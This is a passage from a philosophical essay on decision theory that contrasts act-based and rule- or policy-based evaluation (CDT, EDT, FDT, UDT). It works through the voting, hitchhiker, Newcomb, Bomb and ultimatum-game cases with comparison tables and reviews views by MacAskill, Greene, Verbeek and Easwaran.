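A more generous measure avoids that result but requires people to act as if others would join them when they won't. Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, raises a similar objection to rule consequentialism. Imagine that poverty would end if 90 per cent of well-off people gave to charity. Fewer give, and the people who run the charities resent this so much that they do more harm than good with the money. A theory based on what would happen at 90 per cent acceptance still requires people to give. Choosing another level doesn't help, because we can change the example so that donations do harm below that level. Generalized act consequentialism would have the same problem if its measure of similarity covered people who won't give.

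### Two other ways to keep acts

Salomon thinks that people who ask "what if everyone did that?" are making just one kind of objection, that someone is making an exception of herself. A person who drops litter in a clean street relies on her neighbours to carry theirs home. That is unfair to them, and an act consequentialist can count the unfairness as part of the outcome. If 900 others are going to vote and the unfairness of staying home is as bad as a loss of 5, the next person should vote, because voting is a loss of only 1.

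This works like giving the hitchhiker a conscience, and it requires no new decision theory. But it can't help the 1,000 people who all expect one another to stay home. If no one else votes, someone who stays home isn't relying on anybody, so she treats nobody unfairly.

Salomon also has to specify what "that" refers to. If everyone became a dentist there would be a famine, but a farmer who retrains as a dentist does nothing unfair if plenty of her neighbours enjoy farming. Salomon therefore describes the farmer's act as pursuing her dreams, which everyone in her community could do without causing a famine. The difficulty is explaining why this description is right, much as Aumann had to explain which offers a responder's rule should treat alike.

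Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, keeps act consequentialism but extends what counts as a consequence. One of his main examples comes from the philosopher Donald Regan. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The numbers give the value of the result for the whole world:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

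If neither pushes, neither could have improved the result by acting differently alone. Ordinary act consequentialism therefore seems to approve of what each did, although they would have had 10 if both had pushed. Baum argues that this verdict depends on treating the other person's choice as settled. Until Poof acts, the consequence of Whiff's act is the choice it leaves to Poof. If Whiff pushes, Poof can choose between 10 and 0, and if he doesn't, between 0 and 6.

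Baum then needs a way to compare the choices that people leave to one another, and he considers several. If we compare the best results still available, pushing is better, 10 to 6. If we treat Poof's two acts as equally likely, pushing is better, 5 to 3. If we compare the worst results, pushing and not pushing tie at 0. Unlike Greene and Levinstein, Baum does not have to assume that Whiff and Poof think alike.

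The two methods that favour pushing do not solve the voting problem. If one person stays home, 800 of the other 999 can still vote, for a total of 99,200. If she votes, 799 others can join her, for the same total. If we compare the best available results, each person may therefore stay home, and if they all do, the measure fails. If we instead assume that each of the others is equally likely to vote or stay home, it is almost impossible that exactly 799 will vote, so she should stay home. Baum accepts that even an improved act consequentialism can't guarantee the best joint result in some important cases, but he denies that this is a reason to give it up.

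### People and situations

Harsanyi's *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985) defines the correct moral rule as the one that would do the most good if "followed by all morally motivated people in all similar situations". This definition generalises across both people and situations, whereas a policy in decision theory generalises only across the situations one agent might face.

Generalising across situations does not help a lone voter. Suppose she expects ten votes like the first one and is sure that nobody else will ever take part. Always voting is worth −10 and never voting is worth 0. Because nobody responds to her policy, its value is the sum of the values of her ten acts, and the best policy consists of the ten best acts, as it did for the doctor. Salomon similarly notes that a neighbourhood would still be pleasant if one person dropped litter every day but everyone else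 took theirs home. For the hitchhiker, however, it doesn't matter how many other people pay their drivers, because her driver is judging only her.

The two kinds of generalising also need different justifications. When an agent ranks policies, she uses her own probabilities to weigh her possible loss in one situation against her possible gain in another. A rule for many people may impose a loss on one person to benefit another. Under "vote if your number is 800 or lower", number 5 loses 1 and number 900 loses nothing. To prefer that rule, number 5 has to care about the others' gains or accept a moral reason to count them. The supporters also have to coordinate. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, reports that Harsanyi later described people as first choosing a moral code together and then pursuing their own interests within it. A lone agent can adopt a policy without anyone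 else's agreement, although she may have trouble keeping to it.

Someone who cares only about herself will usually see no reason to follow the group's best rule. At the best shared probability, her vote costs her 1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning her 100, which is worth 0.001. But suppose she follows FDT and knows that the other 999 people are exact copies of her, each using a separate random device. If all 1,000 vote with probability *p*, her expected gain is 100 × *P(p)* − *p*, which is the total value *V(p)* divided by 1,000. She would therefore choose the same probability as Harsanyi's rule utilitarians, about 0.847, without caring about anyone else.

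## Whether one device covers all the cases

Voters who follow FDT and reason alike can do as well as a group of rule utilitarians, but the theory helps little in the case of Eve and her apple. The best policy has differed from the best acts in seven cases, for different reasons.

| Case | Condition that fails | Act evaluation | Rule evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage lottery | Preferences obey expected utility theory | Take the certain million | Gamble |
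| Toxin and hitchhiker | A policy affects the outcome only through the acts it produces | Leave the toxin, keep the $1,000 | Drink the toxin, pay the driver |
| Transparent boxes and Bomb | The same condition, but the predictor acts before the agent can plan | Take both boxes, pay $100 for Right | Leave the $1,000, take Left and burn |
| Absent-minded driver | The agent knows which decision point she has reached | Permits the best plan, and sometimes worse ones | Leave with probability 1/3 |
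| Satan's apple | The number of choices is finite | Take every piece | Stop after some large number of pieces |
| Ultimatum game | Calculation is free and rules distinguish every situation | Accept the 20 marks | Refuse, if the rule can't make an exception for anonymous offers |
| Voting | There is one decision maker | Stay home if nobody else is likely to vote | Vote with a probability of about 0.85 |

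The third column follows CDT. EDT gives the same result in most rows, though its followers may vote if they think their choice is evidence of what others will do. Evaluating rules doesn't always give a definite answer, because Eve has no best stopping point and the responder's rule depends on which exceptions he can make.

### Four devices

There are four main ways to get an agent to do what the best policy requires: resolute choice, binding, changing what she wants, and FDT's wider view of what depends on her choice.

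| Case | Resolute choice | Binding | Changed utilities | Wider dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage lottery | Works | Works, for a fee | Works | No help |
| Toxin and hitchhiker | Works | Against the rules, or hard to arrange | Works | Works, if she also disregards what she has learned |
| Transparent boxes and Bomb | Usually too late | Usually too late | Works for the boxes only | Works, with the same proviso |
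| Absent-minded driver | Works | Works, but may change the problem | Breaks the tie | Works |
| Satan's apple | Works, with perfect willpower | Works | Works | Little help |
| Ultimatum game | No help | No help if the game is anonymous | Works | Helps only if proposers foresee refusals |
| Voting | No help | Works if enough people join | Works, but too many people vote | Works among similar voters |

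Resolute choice fails wherever the agent had no chance to plan. Greene compares a resolution to an anchor that the agent drops when she recognises the best plan. The agent later judges her act by how good the plan looked at that moment. In Newcomb's problem, she usually learns of the prediction only when she has to choose, so she has made no resolution, and resolute choice then recommends the same act as CDT.

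Resoluteness also concerns only an agent's relation to her own past. A voter can resolve to vote, but her resolution doesn't make anyone else vote, so if she expects the others to stay home, her best plan is to stay home too. In the ultimatum game, a responder who can recognise anonymous offers would plan to accept them, so being resolute gives him no reason to refuse.

Binding has the same problem with timing. It can also achieve more than the best policy. If the absent-minded driver, before leaving the bar, could program his car to leave at the second exit, he would get 4, three times the value of his best policy. But he would then have an option that the original problem excludes, and Meacham makes this complaint about using binding to excuse a theory. Voters could bind themselves with a pledge that takes effect only when 800 people have signed it, so nobody who signed would have to fear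 making the trip for nothing.

Changing the agent's utilities works in the most rows of the table. The gambler in the two-stage lottery gambles if abandoning a plan lowers her utility by more than about 0.14, the difference between her two options when she reaches the choice. A small change is enough even for Eve. Suppose she dislikes taking things from Satan, so that each piece she accepts lowers her utility by 0.001. She takes the ninth piece, which is worth about 0.002, but refuses the tenth, which is worth slightly less than 0.001, and every later one. She keeps Eden and ends up with a utility of about 0.989.

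However, each case needs a different feeling, and it must have the right strength. If every supporter of the measure feels a duty to vote that outweighs the trip, all 1,000 vote, and 200 of them make the trip needlessly. In the Bomb case, the agent takes the Left box only if she would rather burn to death than pay $100 or depart from her policy. Someone with that preference doesn't face the hard choice that MacAskill described. In every row, an agent with changed utilities still does what she judges best at the moment of choice, so this device extends act evaluation to more cases without replacing it.

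Wider dependence does not help the gambler because nobody predicts her choice. Eve's case is less clear. The offers are numbered, so under FDT accepting piece 37 is a different output from accepting piece 38, and she can still take them one at a time. She compares taking everything (−9) with taking nothing (0) only if she treats every offer as the same question.

### Three separate questions

FDT makes two changes to CDT. The agent counts the prediction as depending on her choice, and she ranks her options as if she had not yet seen what is in the boxes. In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, the first change is enough to make her take one box. When she can see the million, it takes both changes to make her do so.

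*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates these changes by dividing decision theory into three questions. The first is how to score a prospect, a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The second is what to suppose when considering an act, which determines the prospect attached to it. The third is how choices at different times should fit together. CDT, EDT and FDT differ on the second question. The gambler's trouble comes from how she scores prospects combined with how she relates her later choice to her earlier one.

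This also explains why a resolute agent and an updateless one can behave alike for different reasons. The resolute agent follows a plan because she adopted it earlier, while the updateless agent follows the policy that she ranks highest from an earlier standpoint. An agent could do both by choosing a policy from that standpoint and then carrying it out without recalculating it.

The post looks for combinations of answers that would be coherent under all conditions and finds none. Each repair prevents one kind of failure but has a drawback, such as requiring the agent to keep to a plan she would now like to revise. This fits the table of devices. An agent with the Allais preferences who also faces predictors has two separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

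The philosopher Brian Weatherson's Single Choice Principle would remove much of the conflict. It applies to problems in which the agent makes only one real choice. If she can rationally decide in advance to do something at a certain point, then doing it must be rational when she gets there. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* objects that the two judgements may be about different things. In advance, the gambler assesses the whole lottery, including the 89 tickets on which she never gets to choose, whereas at the point of choice she assesses only what is left. According to the post, Weatherson accepts that someone who violates the principle need not be open to a sure loss.

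A theorist could also use different standards in different cases. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, argues that consequentialists about rational choice should stop assuming that maximising the same quantity always makes an option permissible. A theorist who accepts this would not have to find a single device, but she would still need a principled way to tell which standard applies. Otherwise she could pick whichever standard gives the answer she likes.

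### Judging acts and dispositions separately

Decision theory may not need a single device that covers all the cases. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a theorist can keep act evaluation and still get most of what attracts people to its rivals. He begins with the idea of an evaluative focal point, the thing a theory assesses. This is usually an act, but a theory can also assess characters, motives, dispositions or sets of rules.

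Hooker's rule consequentialism evaluates sets of rules directly but evaluates acts only indirectly. MacAskill proposes global expected utility theory, which evaluates everything directly. On this theory, the right act is the one with the highest expected utility, and the same standard applies to rules and anything else we assess.

The hitchhiker in the desert should therefore be disposed to pay, but once she is home, keeping the money is the right act. MacAskill sees no contradiction in this, because the disposition to pay is rational and the act of paying is irrational. He rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" because nothing is both.

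MacAskill prefers the causal version of the theory, which supports the best policy less reliably than this example suggests, because the value of a disposition changes over time. Once the hitchhiker is home, her disposition has already saved her, and from then on it will only make her pay. It is still worth keeping if she may need another such ride and can't drop the disposition for one evening. A chance of about one in a thousand that her life will again depend on the driver is enough, because another rescue is worth roughly $1 million to her and she has to pay $1,000. MacAskill similarly says that it is best to be someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas if one will face many of them and others can tell what sort of person one is.

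The agent with the transparent boxes has no such reason. If the prediction is in the past and nobody will predict her again, acquiring a disposition to leave the $1,000 can't benefit her. The same is true of the agent facing the bomb. In these cases, global CDT recommends both the act that ordinary CDT recommends and a disposition to perform it, so its advice differs from UDT's.

When the best disposition and the best act conflict, someone may want to know which verdict to follow. The hitchhiker can't both act on the best disposition and perform the best act. MacAskill can answer that "What should I do?" is a question about acts, so she should keep the money. A rule theorist will say that this withdraws the theory's support for the disposition to pay. The theory gives clear verdicts on the disposition and the act separately, but it doesn't give her a single piece of advice that she can follow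 both in the desert and after she gets home.

Some writers think existing theory can handle the predictions too. Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria*, argues that an agent who reflects on her own future decisions can rationally drink the toxin and take one box while remaining a causal decision theorist, and that this account includes resolute choice. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency* treats the boxes as an ordinary conflict between plans and later choices, like the one Kydland and Prescott found in government policy, and concludes that understanding them requires no new decision theory. The comparison fits an agent who hears about the prediction before it is made, but one who hears about it afterwards has made no earlier choice that could conflict with her later one.

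### A criterion or a procedure

Defenders of act evaluation can also say that FDT and CDT answer different questions. MacAskill makes this point with the distinction between a criterion and a procedure, which act utilitarians use to justify rules against lying.

CDT can be read as a criterion, on which an act is rational only if no available act has better expected effects, or as a procedure, which is to work out which act meets that criterion and then perform it. Someone can accept the criterion without recommending the procedure. A causal decision theorist designing a machine might well make it leave the $1,000 in the transparent box if predictors were going to examine the design first. Designing the machine is itself an act, and by the causal criterion she should choose the design that will do best.

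Yudkowsky and Soares often praise FDT for making its followers richer over their lives. According to MacAskill, that makes FDT a candidate for the best procedure, not a rival to the causal criterion. He also doubts that it would be the best procedure, since the best one for humans would consist mostly of rough heuristics. Bentham's Bulldog is stricter, holding that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A commenter replied that this was a way to "define your way to victory".

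The commenter has a point, because a theorist can also propose a rule as a criterion. On one version, an act is rational only if the agent would perform it by following the decision procedure with the highest expected value over her whole life. This contradicts CDT directly, because it implies that paying the driver is itself rational, and not merely the result of a sensible procedure.

Greene offers a narrower version, on which the rational act is the one recommended by the decision theory that is most effective for the problem at hand. The two versions can give different answers if people have only a few simple procedures to choose from. Suppose one procedure does better than another by 10 in each of 100 everyday choices and worse by 500 in a single problem with a predictor. Over a lifetime it does better by 500, so the first version favours it even in the problem with the predictor, where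 Greene's version favours the other procedure. An agent who could combine the two procedures would have no reason to lose the 500.

Someone who accepts the causal criterion and someone who accepts a rule criterion may therefore design the same machine and raise their children in the same way. They still disagree about whether the hitchhiker, once at her front door, would be making a mistake if she paid. That disagreement may not matter much to someone who wants to know how to build an agent, but it is the main question for someone who wants to know what makes a choice rational.

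### Who ends up richer

The most common argument for a rule criterion is that those who follow the best rule do better. Greene tries to make this precise by treating decision problems as imaginary experiments. A decision problem describes what the agent believes, so Greene first supposes that those beliefs are accurate. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the predictor is right about her, the predictor is right in 99 per cent of trials. One can then work out how well different acts, or different decision theories, do on average.

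Imagine that 1,000 agents who follow the best policy face the transparent boxes, along with 1,000 who always take both. If the predictor is right about exactly 99 per cent of each group, the results are as follows:

| | Leave the $1,000 if box B is full | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| See a full box | 990 agents, $1,000,000 each | 10 agents, $1,001,000 each |
| See an empty box | 10 agents, $1,000 each | 990 agents, $1,000 each |
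| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Agents who take only the full box when they see one get $1,000 less than agents who take both. The two groups do equally well when the box is empty, but the first group is about ninety times richer on average because nearly all its members see a full box. A causal decision theorist compares only agents who see the same thing, since an act can't change what is in the box. Greene compares the averages, since the way agents decide determines whether they are likely to see a full box. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about whether an experimenter should vary the act or the way of deciding.

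Greene argues for varying the decision theory. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but it would be odd if rationality did too. Among people who are equal in those other respects, the rational ones should do best.

Schwarz accepts the odd result that people who irrationally leave the $1,000 mostly end up richer, and he sees no reason to change which choice is called rational. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, likewise hold that a person who takes the $1,000 and misses out on riches is in an absurd position but is not irrational.

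Greene thinks that defenders of act evaluation should say something like this, but he objects when they add that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever decision theory leads them to do so. Greene allows only tests of this kind, which he calls theory-extensional because their conditions for reward and punishment are specified without reference to the agent's decision theory. MacAskill points out that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to adopt any other theory. Greene can set that example aside, because counting it against FDT would be like calling a flu drug ineffective after someone had poisoned all the patients who took it.

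MacAskill's other examples are harder to exclude. If long-dead predictors filled some opaque boxes and he doesn't know whether his child's is one of them, he hopes that she will take one box. If he knows what is in the box and she doesn't, he hopes that she will take both. Only the parent's information differs between the two cases. To say which theory does best, we therefore have to specify from whose point of view, and whether before or after the prediction.

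MacAskill finds several ways of judging success in Yudkowsky and Soares's article. They sometimes measure it over an agent's life and sometimes by the average result if she faced the same problem repeatedly. They also sometimes consider only "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or include her results in situations that she knows she isn't in. As the Bomb case showed, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. Demski proposes using the agent's prior, but that won't persuade someone who thinks the agent should use her present information.

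Greene's own measure counts the causal effects of having a decision theory, so the experiment begins when the agent could first adopt one. If the predictor made his forecast before she was born, her theory can't have influenced it. Greene thinks comparing one-boxers with two-boxers would then test whatever produced the agents, not how rationally they decide. So even this version of the success argument gives her no reason to take one box if the prediction came early enough, although the problem looks the same to her.

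Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment. He doesn't think this counts against the approach, because no act is best in every situation either. His standard for choosing a theory would stay fixed while the theory it selected varied with the problem. But then the experiments support a way of testing rules more than they support any particular rule.

### Verbeek against success as the test

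Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, denies that success can settle which way of choosing is rational, even for a single agent who faces no predictors. He is arguing against the view, which he attributes to Gauthier and McClennen, that a procedure is rational if and only if it brings success. A single result can't show whether a choice was rational, because someone who turns down a certain dollar for a 10 per cent chance of $100 has made a reasonable bet even if she loses. So Verbeek concentrates on choices over time in which the agent knows what each act will lead to.

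The philosopher David Velleman objects that choosing a procedure because it brings success is already a practical choice, which requires a standard of rational choice. Using success as that standard assumes part of what we wanted to justify. Verbeek thinks this objection convinces only people who regard accepting a theory of rationality as believing something true. A pragmatist would say that we should accept whichever theory it benefits us to accept, and that no further justification is necessary.

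The toxin puzzle shows the difference. Resolute people can win the million, but they win it for being resolute, before anyone drinks the toxin. A pragmatist counts this benefit in favour of resolute choice like any other, while a critic thinks it resembles a reward for holding a belief. A person in Stalin's Russia might have been safer if she believed everything the party claimed, but her safety was not evidence for those claims.

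Gauthier rejects this comparison. Someone can see that a badly supported belief would make her life go better and still think it irrational, but she can't think an act irrational if she sees that it would make her life go better. Verbeek answers that Gauthier should have compared an act's success with a belief's truth. Nobody can recognise that a claim is true and still think it irrational to believe it, so the comparison holds. A good method of choosing can lead to failure, just as a good method of forming beliefs sometimes leads to a false one. Verbeek concludes that a rational procedure need not always succeed, though the agent must have good reason to expect that it will.

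He adds three examples in which an agent ranks A first when A, B and C are all available, but prefers C to A when B is gone. She must first choose between taking B and continuing, and if she continues she chooses between A and C. In one example, she wants to keep her greatest possible regret as small as she can. The options pay the following amounts, depending on which of three events occurs:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret, all three options | Greatest regret, A and C only |
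|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

Regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same event. With all three options available, A is best. Once she has passed up B, her maximum regret is 8 for A and 6 for C, so C looks better. But Verbeek points out that she could still regret not having taken B. If she keeps including B when calculating regret, A remains best, so she should be resolute.

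In the second example, someone would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop, but foresees that the craving would be too strong. He should be sophisticated and not start. In the third, a boy, Mark, finds girls "yucky" and expects to change his mind in a year or so. He could prevent himself from acting on the change by going to a military school for boys, which he would hate. Verbeek thinks he should do nothing and let his preferences change, as a myopic agent would.

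Two of the examples rely on something other than the structure of the choice. The addict has limited willpower, while the ideal agent of decision theory can do whatever she decides. Mark should stay at his school because he doesn't yet understand what he would be missing, and Verbeek admits that this goes beyond judging means to given ends. The regret example is the most damaging to the success argument. The agent's ranking of A and C depends on whether she still takes B into account, so we can't tell whether she has succeeded until we decide whether she should, which is close to deciding whether she should be resolute.

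Verbeek suggests treating success as one of several considerations and weighing it together with the details of the case. This avoids the circularity, but it means that theories cannot be ranked by their results alone.

### A counterpart that may already exist

Some readers of this dispute think decision theory already has its version of rule utilitarianism. In a comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says CDT and FDT are both right. In his view, CDT identifies the rational act and FDT identifies the rational algorithm for making decisions. He says the conflict between them is familiar from act and rule utilitarianism.

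Easwaran sorts the theories by what they evaluate and how. CDT and EDT evaluate acts, while FDT evaluates algorithms, or what the statistician Leonard Savage would have called the one "grand" decision about what to do in every possible situation. CDT and FDT evaluate an act or algorithm by what it would bring about, while EDT evaluates an act by what it is correlated with.

| | Judged by what it would bring about | Judged by what it is correlated with |
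|---|---|---|
| Acts | CDT | EDT |
| Whole plans or algorithms | FDT | – |

His comment leaves the last cell empty, but Meacham's cohesive decision theory would fit there on its evidential reading. The table shows two separate disputes. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to evaluate an act, and act and rule theorists disagree about whether the act is the right thing to evaluate. Newcomb's problem raises both at once, which is one reason it is so confusing.

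Yudkowsky rejects this description of FDT in a reply on the same page. He says that the agent's algorithm is fixed and that she determines its output. She doesn't imagine replacing the algorithm with another. UDT fits Easwaran's second row more easily.

Schmied disagrees for another reason. Defenders of FDT and UDT say that leaving the $1,000 is the correct act, although it looks irrational when considered by itself, and not only that a good algorithm would leave it. Schmied thinks they are right. Rule utilitarians in ethics likewise hold that keeping Ross's promise is the right act, rather than accepting the act utilitarian's verdict on the act and evaluating only the rule.

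Easwaran's view is therefore closer to MacAskill's global theory, in which acts and dispositions each have their own standard, than to rule utilitarianism. UDT, as Schmied understands it, is closer to rule utilitarianism because the best policy determines which act is correct. A defender of UDT has to say that the agent facing the bomb is rational to take the Left box, whereas Easwaran can say that her algorithm is rational but that she should not follow it this time.
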